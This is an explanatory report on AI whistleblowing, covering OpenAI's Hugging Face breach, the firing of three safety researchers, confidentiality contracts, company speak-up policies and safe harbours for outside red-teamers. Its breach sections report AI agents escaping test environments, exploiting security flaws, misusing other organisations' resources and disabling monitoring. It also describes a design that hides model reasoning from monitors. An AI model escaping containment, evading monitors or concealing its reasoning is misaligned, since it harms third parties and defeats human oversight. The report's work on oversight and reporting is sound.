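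Timing would be much better evidence for the test engineer. Suppose she reports one incident in five years and the company dismisses her within a month. If the dismissal date had nothing to do with the report, the chance of it falling in that month would be one in 60. Courts that infer a motive from timing should therefore ask how often the worker raised concerns.

OpenAI may also be unable to publish its evidence, even if it is good, without exposing the colleague who complained. Her co-workers have only two conflicting statements and cannot tell which is true.

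### Staff warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives with concerns that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes the emails, which the Times had seen. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

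Among the warnings at AI companies described here, this one is the closest to an incident report. The employees reported a hazard, a specific weakness in a specific activity, to people who could fix it. They did not predict the attack on Hugging Face in the emails as the Times describes them, but an incident of roughly the kind they feared came later.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. He added that OpenAI had recognised that it needed to improve its safety work faster.

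There is some evidence, but no proof, that better monitoring could have stopped the breach. On 29 October OpenAI said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the events through them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). But OpenAI built those monitors after the attack, when its engineers knew what to look for, so monitors designed in the spring might have missed it.

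The two employees weren't the only source of warning. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports on OpenAI's technical account of the breach, published in August. In the weeks before the attack, the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. These signs were traces in computer systems, not further warnings from staff. They suggest that the employees had identified a real gap, because proper monitoring is supposed to catch such traces.

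The problem here was futility rather than fear, and futility also ranked higher in the NHS staff survey. The employees spoke up through the channel that most companies recommend, and the Times does not describe any punishment. In the earlier model, an engineer who sees a 10% risk of retaliation reports if she thinks the chance of a fix is above 25%. If she hears that executives turned down two colleagues because of a release date, she might well lower her estimate from 30% to 20%, and she would then keep quiet even though nobody had threatened her.

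Outside researchers also told the Times that they had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed the company's code and users' chat logs. They said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. Pusateri said the company acts promptly when researchers report a flaw. These were ordinary security flaws, not AI incidents, but the same kind of people test AI models from outside.

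### The dismissal of three safety researchers

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account of both sides.

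OpenAI first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. It has not disclosed what the violations were.

The three gave their accounts on social media. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished doing so. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

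Korbak's account conflicts with OpenAI's. Forlini writes that the company did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. A written reason would have settled the question of what OpenAI told Korbak, though it might not have been the real reason.

#### Phones, Signal and a suspected leak

OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones. According to Constantin, it found that they had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, and had set the messages to delete after a chosen time.

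Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI fired three researchers it suspected of passing details of model designs to an outside expert. All three deny having given outsiders any of OpenAI's secrets.

The suspicion followed an article that The Information published on 1 September about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. Fortune (2026) identifies the technique as a looped Transformer, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly. This lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, so humans and monitoring programs have less to read. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. The three researchers deny being The Information's source.

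OpenAI had another reason to worry about leaks. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room used by executives, according to Free Press Journal. After such an arrest, a company might investigate any employee's unexplained contact with outsiders, whatever the employee's views on safety.

Disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve because the deleted chats may have included evidence that would prove the researchers leaked a design or clear them. People use the setting to hide misconduct, but also because they worry about hackers or don't want old chats on their phones. Its use is weak evidence of a leak unless OpenAI can show that other employees rarely used it with outside contacts.

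The phone checks could also expose other people who report incidents. Suppose the test engineer privately asks an outside researcher whether her log shows a serious problem. Even if the researcher keeps her name secret and Signal encrypts their conversation, an employer who can look at her phone will still see whom she has been talking to.

#### The letter of 8 October

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three fired researchers answered in a four-page letter to three of OpenAI's committees and advisory bodies, among them the Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that OpenAI's statements to staff and the public about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They urged the company to keep its advanced models easy to monitor and to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. They also worried that it would use the dismissals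 to justify ending or restricting METR's work.

They also said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Balesni shared some material, thinking it was safe to share, but OpenAI may have disagreed. In a similar dispute in 2024, Aschenbrenner also said he had removed the sensitive parts of a document before sending it to outside researchers. In both cases, both sides may be honest but disagree about what counts as sensitive. Staff whose work includes talking to outsiders are especially exposed to such disagreements because they share material every week. A manager who wants to get rid of one of them can probably find something questionable in a year of messages.

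OpenAI replied the next day in a statement quoted in AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It also said that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas, agreed that advanced models should remain monitorable, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

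Those contracts are a partial test of the researchers' fears. If OpenAI gives METR or a similar group as much access as before, it will be harder to argue that the company wanted to end outside scrutiny. This would not explain the dismissals, since a company can want auditors and still resent an employee for being frank with them.

Two of the three had investigated a breach that OpenAI had already disclosed, and their letter is largely about policy. On the public record, none of the three had reported an incident that the company was hiding. The case is still directly relevant to incident reporting, because Korbak's job was to explain an incident to an outside evaluator. Employees in that role will give evaluators guarded answers if they think a frank answer could end their careers.

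Also, no one outside OpenAI has shown that the researchers broke its rules. The best evidence either way would be records of how the company treated other employees who shared edited documents, used disappearing messages or kept access they no longer needed.

### Questions from Congress

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. The letter had 11 sets of questions and a response deadline of 13 November.

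According to Constantin, the lawmakers asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. That may be the most valuable question, since it covers people the press has never heard of.

But a letter from individual members of Congress does not compel anyone to answer, and a company can reply without saying much. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar about the breach did not mention the two employees' warnings. They learned about those from the New York Times a month later.

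### What California's complaint says about staff

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. No court has yet tested these allegations.

In the introduction, Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Bonta uses the quotation to explain why control over such models is urgent. The employees were giving a general warning about the pace of AI, not reporting on how OpenAI ran its tests.

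He does allege that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. But the signs he describes came from agents that had already left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. These signs match the missed traces in OpenAI's own August report, whereas the two employees had sent their emails months earlier. Treating the emails as warnings about those signs would imply that staff told executives about escaped agents and executives did nothing, a much more serious charge than the evidence supports.

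The complaint better shows why regulators need insiders. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It did admit to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these.

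At least two-thirds of the incidents had therefore stayed inside the company, where only employees could have known about them. Some may have been trivial. A model that reached a blocked website for two seconds and one that broke into a hospital could both count as a loss of control, and without details nobody can tell how serious the 53 or more undisclosed incidents were.

Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports the company had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta used some of OpenAI's own publications against it, including its October admission that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

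Lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed that, but also that much of Bonta's case is about what OpenAI allegedly kept back.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided the risk of dismissal by resigning in September 2026 before he publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within weeks, the speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, asked him to testify at a hearing on AI on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Anthropic was sending the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were also sending representatives.

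Coxon gained a public platform very quickly, and the account of his case contains no claim of retaliation. His case doesn't show that Anthropic treats critics better than OpenAI does, because he no longer had a job at Anthropic to lose. A fair comparison would need an Anthropic employee who said the same things and wanted to stay.

An employee who resigns loses access to the logs, as well as pay and unvested shares. Coxon could still warn that AI may become too powerful to control, because that argument doesn't depend on access to the logs. If the test engineer resigned in order to speak, she could describe one escape but wouldn't learn about later ones.

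One of the bills before the Council would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the fines the city recovers. It would do little for someone like Coxon, who warned about the direction of the whole industry rather than a specific violation.

### An AI tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The best-documented report of a faulty AI system in this period came from a government office. In October 2020 a technologist joined the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) through the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme to help speed up decisions on veterans' disability benefits. The VA already had an AI tool for this, which it expected to cut three to five days from each decision and save $1.5 million in labour.

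The fellow tested the tool and found that it made wrong predictions. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes what happened next.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | He tells his supervisor that the claimed gains are not real. A larger analysis, of 716,000 claims, finds that the tool slows decisions by five days on average and by nine weeks in complicated cases |
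| April 2021 | He publishes a blog post about the problems, with the VA's approval |
| After the post | The VA repackages the tool without changing the underlying classifier and puts it back into use |
| May 2021 | He takes the matter to the chief technology officer |
| July 2021 | The officer recommends ending his contract. The next day the VA withdraws the tool because it probably does not reduce waiting times. It removes him on 7 July, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful" |
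| September 2026 | A federal appeals court revives his whistleblower claim |

This was an AI incident because the tool was delaying veterans' benefits. The fellow reported the problem through his managers, with supporting data, and his employer in effect agreed with him by withdrawing the tool.

He still lost his position the same week. If the removal was retaliation, being right did not protect him, contrary to the assumption in Ercole's model. Embarrassment could explain this, since a manager who has put a tool back into use against advice looks worse when the adviser turns out to be right.

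The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, dismissed his appeal at the first stage without considering the merits. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, held that he had alleged gross mismanagement in enough detail for the Board to hear the case. The court did not decide whether the VA retaliated, but he can now make his case to the Board, more than five years after he lost his position. The VA can still argue that it ended his contract for another reason, though the good performance rating does not support that argument.

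One judge wrote separately that the ruling should not discourage agencies from experimenting with ways to clear the backlog of claims, but noted that the VA seemed to have ignored reasonable attempts to raise concerns. The worry about discouraging experiments is fair, since new tools often fail. But the fellow's complaint was that the VA had put the tool back into use after he told the agency it had failed, not that the VA had tried it in the first place.

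His evidence was also easier to use than that in a typical dispute at an AI company. He had 716,000 records, a measurable outcome and the VA's permission to publish, while the test engineer has one log, which her employer owns and considers secret.

### How retaliation might work

The cases show several ways an employer could punish someone for a report without admitting it. OpenAI's exit agreements tied a departing employee's equity to silence. A company could also apply confidentiality rules more strictly to critics than to others, let a contract or a team quietly end, or refuse to put the reason for a dismissal in writing. Only the exit agreements are beyond serious dispute, while the others are possibilities consistent with the facts.

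Rules on confidential information probably matter most for AI incidents. Google cited breaches of them when it dismissed Mitchell, as did OpenAI when it dismissed Aschenbrenner and, in 2026, the three researchers. Companies may use such rules as a pretext, or people who care a great deal about safety may be more likely to break them, because they copy documents as evidence and ask outsiders for advice. Both can happen at the same company.

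The second reading is still worrying. If conscientious employees regularly break the rules by doing what a careful reporter would do, the rules will deter reports even when managers apply them honestly.

### How colleagues read a dismissal

Wang told people still at OpenAI that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". In the earlier example, a colleague who sees one reporter dismissed raises her estimate of the probability that her company punishes reporters from 20% to 71%. If she sees three dismissed and treats each dismissal as independent evidence, her estimate rises above 99%.

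OpenAI dismissed the three together, after what it describes as one investigation, so she should treat the dismissals as closer to one piece of evidence than to three. But people who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a week may not reason so carefully, and the company has published little that would help them.

It is hard to tell whether staff fell silent. The claim that they were afraid comes from the three people OpenAI had dismissed, who had an interest in the dispute but also knew their colleagues well. In late November, more than two dozen sources told Axios that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies also had fears about unreleased models.

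The dismissals did not stop everyone from talking, though perhaps twice as many people would have talked without them. They may also have led people to warn the press instead of their managers, which California's law does not protect. These warnings were again general, so they revealed much less about who made them than a description of one escape would.

### Rates and motives

Like the earlier collections of well-known whistleblowers, these cases cannot show how often AI companies retaliate, because journalists rarely hear about reports that went well or concerns that nobody reported. Most of the disputes described here involve OpenAI, perhaps because it retaliates more, its staff are more willing to go public, or the press watches it more closely.

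Motive is almost as difficult. Several managers usually take part in a dismissal, and they may have different reasons. One may be angry about a safety memo, another may care only about a leaked document, and the chief executive may know only that both recommend firing the person. The contributing-factor test doesn't assume that the company had a single "real" reason, but somebody still has to read the managers' messages and question them under oath.

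OpenAI could help with both problems. It says it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It could let an independent body identify the employees who raised a safety concern in a given year, along with similar colleagues who raised none, and compare what share of each group had left a year later. If 6% of the first group and 5% of the second had left, the company's statement would be much easier to believe. If the figures were 25% and 5%, its staff would have good reason to be afraid, even if the company had a plausible explanation for each departure.

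## Company contracts, speak-up policies and terms for outside researchers

Anyone who obtains a contract can read what it forbids, whereas a manager's reason for dismissing someone is hard to prove. Two kinds of clause matter most for people who report AI incidents. A confidentiality clause forbids workers from revealing the company's secrets. A non-disparagement clause forbids current or former workers from criticising the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret.

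### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox published the papers that OpenAI gave to departing employees. The employees had 60 days to sign a general release or lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. People who sign a release usually give up only the right to sue, but OpenAI's release also barred them from disparaging the company for life and from revealing that the agreement existed. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed.

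Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained the provision. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI's record of never cancelling equity is weak evidence that the provision was harmless, because a threat can work without being carried out.

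Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's other agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that the agreements could have penalised workers for taking concerns to federal regulators, and made them waive their right to whistleblower awards. A spokesperson said OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) reports that five senators asked the company to promise not to enforce the old terms and to remove any other provision it could use to penalise people who raise concerns.

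### What the law already forbids

The complaint relied on federal protections for people who contact the SEC. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC penalised the contractor KBR over a confidentiality clause, although it knew of nobody the clause had silenced. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The rule therefore also applies to privately held companies, such as OpenAI in 2024.

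But the rule covers only securities violations. Suppose the test engineer's company had told investors that it tests all its models offline. The log showing an agent on the internet might then be evidence that the company misled them. If the company had told investors nothing about its tests, the rule would be much harder for her to use.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate any suspected violation of law, without liability under federal or state trade-secret law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can still sue the worker, but cannot collect extra damages or legal fees under the Act.

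The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts let the case go ahead because the court could not yet tell whether the immunity applied. A worker in that position could spend months paying for a defence before winning.

California also bars employers from using non-disparagement clauses to stop workers from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and a separation agreement that includes such a clause must state this exception explicitly. Another state law forbids employers to adopt rules that stop employees from reporting suspected legal violations to the government.

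All these protections depend on a suspected violation of law, and the engineer's near miss may not have been one. California's SB 53 protects some employees of large developers in some of these cases. Ganz and Koch recommend that whistleblower rights override confidentiality agreements generally. They also want to stop companies from forcing people who report incidents into private arbitration before they can go to court.

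### Google DeepMind's request

Some employees in Google DeepMind's London office have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google even after they leave. In November 2026, staff were pressing the company to remove the clause, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Google replied that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new hires. It has not updated the old contracts, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

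*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion about the clause. One argued that if Google can't enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google's spokesperson said the company had always encouraged open dialogue about safety.

The dispute followed public criticism by Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October over Google's work for the Israeli government and the Pentagon. She objected to how customers use the technology and did not report an AI incident. Breese (2026) writes in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori had been prepared for Google to fire her, but thought "being sued by Google is different". After she spoke out, a Google executive told British staff that Google would not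 enforce the clause against people who criticise the company after leaving.

That assurance has some value, but the employees have good reasons to want more. A later executive could change the policy, and it doesn't help current employees. If Google never intends to enforce the clause, it would lose very little by sending everyone a signed release, as OpenAI did in 2024. Doing so wouldn't require renegotiating the contracts.

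British law already limits the clause's effect. The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, and a disclosure about a danger to health or safety can qualify even if nobody broke the law. A DeepMind engineer could therefore report a dangerous incident to a suitable authority despite the clause. The Act would be much less likely to protect her if she told a newspaper that Google was careless about safety in general.

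Companies sometimes enforce these clauses. Meta invoked one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a critical memoir. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes an emergency arbitration ruling that barred her from promoting the book. She faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her case wasn't about an AI incident either, but a penalty of that size could deter an AI engineer with a similar clause in her contract from reporting one.

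### Secrets worth keeping

AI companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. An engineer who publishes an unfixed security flaw may help attackers. When OpenAI (2026) announced its revised speak-up policy, it cited national security as a reason to keep forbidding current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. A company that can't trust its staff with secrets may also restrict access to its logs, so fewer people can notice an incident.

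The need to protect secrets doesn't justify a non-disparagement clause, because the confidentiality clause already covers them. The non-disparagement clause mainly adds a ban on embarrassing the company. It can stop an engineer from telling a reporter that her managers ignored a warning, even if she reveals no weights or code.

A confidentiality clause could also leave safety reports free. For example, it could work like this:

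- Workers may give regulators, legislators and their own lawyers whatever they need to explain a risk, in confidence, whether or not anyone broke the law.
- Weights, complete source code and working passwords stay on the company's machines, where a regulator can inspect them.
- Before sharing a document more widely, a worker may ask a named reviewer to mark any secrets, and may treat it as cleared if the reviewer doesn't answer within five working days.

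The engineer could then send California's Attorney General the log, including the command the agent used to get online, but could not post that command on a blog. The third rule would give both sides a record of what the company had cleared. That would have helped in disputes like those over Leopold Aschenbrenner and Mikita Balesni, who said they had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

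The first rule creates a security risk, since every regulator or lawyer who holds a secret is another target for hackers. That risk is a reason to use secure reporting channels and keep model weights out of reports, but it seems a weak reason to withhold information from regulators.

OpenAI's exception for protected disclosures is narrower than this, because it covers only disclosures that the law protects. But OpenAI promises more in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling the company first, and the company names Congress and California's Attorney General among the possible recipients. A worker would reasonably read this as covering a near miss that broke no law, but it is unclear whether she could rely on it in court.

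The same policy lists as misconduct several things a careful reporter might do, including using unapproved communication channels, disclosing confidential information to third parties, and taking documents outside OpenAI's systems "unless protected by law". An engineer who emails herself a log may not learn whether the law protected her until a judge decides. The policy would be much safer for her if it included instructions for preserving evidence without breaking the rules, such as asking Compliance to lock the log so nobody can delete it.

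### Who has published a policy

OpenAI published its first speak-up policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The non-profit AIWI began campaigning in July 2025 for other developers to do the same. In a survey late that year, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy was not public, but it published part of the policy in December. By the summer of 2026, the institute still could not find a public whistleblowing policy from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. xAI had told an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy covered only its own employees.

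The table draws on OpenAI's text, the institute's 2026 index and AIWI's review, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). If a company has not published a policy, its entries rely heavily on its own survey answers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published? | Yes | Only the policy on its safety framework | Only Google's code of conduct | Only a code of conduct and a harassment policy | No |
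| Who may use it | Staff, contractors and others who provide services | Staff and directors, apparently also research partners | Staff and the extended workforce | "Covered individuals" | Employees |
| Topics | Misconduct and AI safety | Breaches of its safety framework | Breaches of the code, and AI safety | Breaches of the code; an AI protocol is in preparation | Few public details |
| Anonymity | Yes, with replies | Yes, with replies | No anonymous channel with replies found | Planned for AI reports | No anonymous channel with replies found |
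| Who handles reports | Compliance, with other teams | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Few public details | Chief AI Officer and another executive, for AI reports | A designated person |
| Route to the board | If Compliance escalates the report | No separate route found | Separate channel for complaints about executives | None found | None found |
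| Deadlines and feedback | Misconduct: reply within two working days, update within 30 days. AI safety: notice when the review ends, no deadline | None found | No deadline for a first reply; limited commitment to feedback | None found | None found |
| Retaliation | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned, according to xAI |

OpenAI's deadlines are of limited use for AI incidents because they apply to reports of misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of a safety policy. An "AI safety concern", which includes unsafe behaviour by a model, goes through a different process that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. Compliance asks experts whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and may then send the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee.

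At OpenAI, the test engineer could therefore start either process with the same log. If she reported that an agent had reached the internet, the company would promise to tell her when its review ended, but would set no deadline for finishing it. She would get the deadlines and an investigation if she instead reported that a colleague had deliberately left the machine connected. This gives her a reason to accuse a colleague rather than describe a fault.

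OpenAI could give reports of specific incidents the same deadlines as reports of misconduct, since whether an agent reached the internet, for example, is a question of fact. There is a sensible argument for treating concerns about whether a model is safe enough differently, because experts can disagree about that in good faith and no investigator can settle it by interviewing witnesses.

OpenAI asks its extended workforce, including contractors, to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless the misconduct involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. An employer that depends on OpenAI for work, such as an evaluation firm, may be reluctant to pass on bad news.

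Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models. An incident that broke none of those rules would fall under other policies, which Anthropic had not published when AIWI reviewed this one. The officer who receives reports also oversees compliance with the rules, so a report may be an implicit criticism of that officer's work.

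### Two audits that disagree

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The index relies on what companies tell the institute, as with Google, whose policy outsiders can't read.

The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much. For example, the institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous reporting with two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes such a system. The overall score is the average of five category averages, so changing that 0 to 10 would raise OpenAI from 5.4 to 5.6, level with Google.

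The institute also gave OpenAI a 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about executives. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no separate process for misconduct by senior leaders and no way for a reporter to go directly to the board's safety committee. The policy's text supports AIWI's finding, though the institute may have relied on OpenAI's survey answers. Changing that 10 to 0 would put OpenAI back at 5.4.

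AIWI judged the policy fairly favourably overall. OpenAI had expanded it from three pages to 13, at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and produced the most comprehensive published policy of any leading AI developer. However, AIWI found no way to appeal against an outcome. The policy also did not mention the monthly updates to reporters and quarterly reports to directors that California requires, although OpenAI may still provide them.

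### Policies and practice

OpenAI's policy was eight months old when the company dismissed the three safety researchers. Staff can learn little from it about a disputed case like the researchers', because its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a company can describe most punishments that way.

AIWI also warns that an internal policy usually gives American workers no rights they can enforce in court, because their contracts let the company dismiss them at will. They would have to rely on a statute instead. OpenAI could change this by putting the ban on retaliation into its employment contracts.

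Reporting internally first may be riskier than going straight to a regulator. In its review of Anthropic's policy, AIWI writes that people who first reported internally accounted for 75% of successful SEC cases but 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The two figures describe different groups, but treating them as one gives a rough guess that internal reporters are about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who go straight to the SEC (95/75 divided by 5/25). Some difference is unsurprising, since an employer can't easily punish someone whose report it doesn't know about.

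To judge whether a policy works, figures on its use would be much better evidence than its text. A company could publish how many reports it received, how many were anonymous, how long they took to handle and how many of the people who made them later left the company. None of the companies in the table scored above 0 for measuring this, although the Future of Life Institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual statistics on whistleblowing. Anthropic has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy and has informally shared some figures with METR.

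Even these figures would need careful interpretation, because staff who distrust a channel may not use it. The institute suggests a useful check, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The NHS would have missed this demanding standard by about ten percentage points on its broadest question about speaking up.

### What outside researchers risk

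An outside researcher's only contract with a company may be the terms of service she accepted when she opened an account. These terms commonly forbid getting around a model's safeguards, which is often the purpose of a safety test. The company can close her account, usually without having to prove anything.

A ban hinders testing most when a flaw is rare. Suppose an agent leaves its assigned website once in every 200 attempts. A researcher needs about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen. If the company's software closes her account after 50 suspicious requests, she has had only a 22% chance of finding the flaw. Honest testing also closely resembles abuse in automated monitoring, because both involve repeated requests for forbidden things.

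Legal action is less likely but more frightening. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and lets companies sue. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people do not break it merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and testing for biased or dangerous answers may not count as security research.

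Researchers also face a risk under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, which can include software. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research into bias and other flaws in AI. It thought researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. If so, a promise from the companies would help more than a change in copyright law.

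### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or ban someone who tests a system in good faith under stated rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and a technical one, under which it would not close their accounts for such research. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

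One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies vet people in advance, so that the company doesn't have to trust everyone but also can't pick only friendly researchers. Alternatively, the company could keep its automatic bans but offer a fair appeal to anyone who says they were doing research. Vetting is safer for researchers because they know whether they have been approved before they start, but an appeal is easier for those who work alone and have no university to vouch for them.

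The second paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposes ways to handle problems after researchers find them: a standard report form, broad disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a shared centre that passes reports to every developer affected. A prompt that gets past one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models too. Without a shared centre, a researcher would have to find the right contact at each company and risk different terms each time.

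A company can waive only its own claims against researchers, which is a bigger problem for those who test agents than for those who test chatbots. If a researcher's test leads an agent to break into a third party's website, the site's owner can still sue her and prosecutors can still charge her. Researchers who test agents therefore need dummy websites, which the developer could provide.

### What companies promise outsiders

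Most of the companies' existing promises cover ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' data. OpenAI's vulnerability disclosure policy includes a safe harbour for good-faith research, but when it began paying for bug reports in 2023, OpenAI excluded harmful answers and tricks that get past a model's safeguards. Google made similar exclusions in its 2025 reward programme for AI flaws and asked people to report bad answers through the feedback button. xAI takes reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes.

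Anthropic also uses HackerOne, and it rewards people who find ways around the classifiers that screen its models' inputs and outputs. It has a reporting form for security flaws and an email address for other safety problems. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with rewards that cover some catastrophic risks. These programmes give researchers somewhere to send reports, but having an email address to write to doesn't protect them from having their accounts banned. A company could easily fix this by promising not to ban anyone for tests that they describe in a good-faith report.

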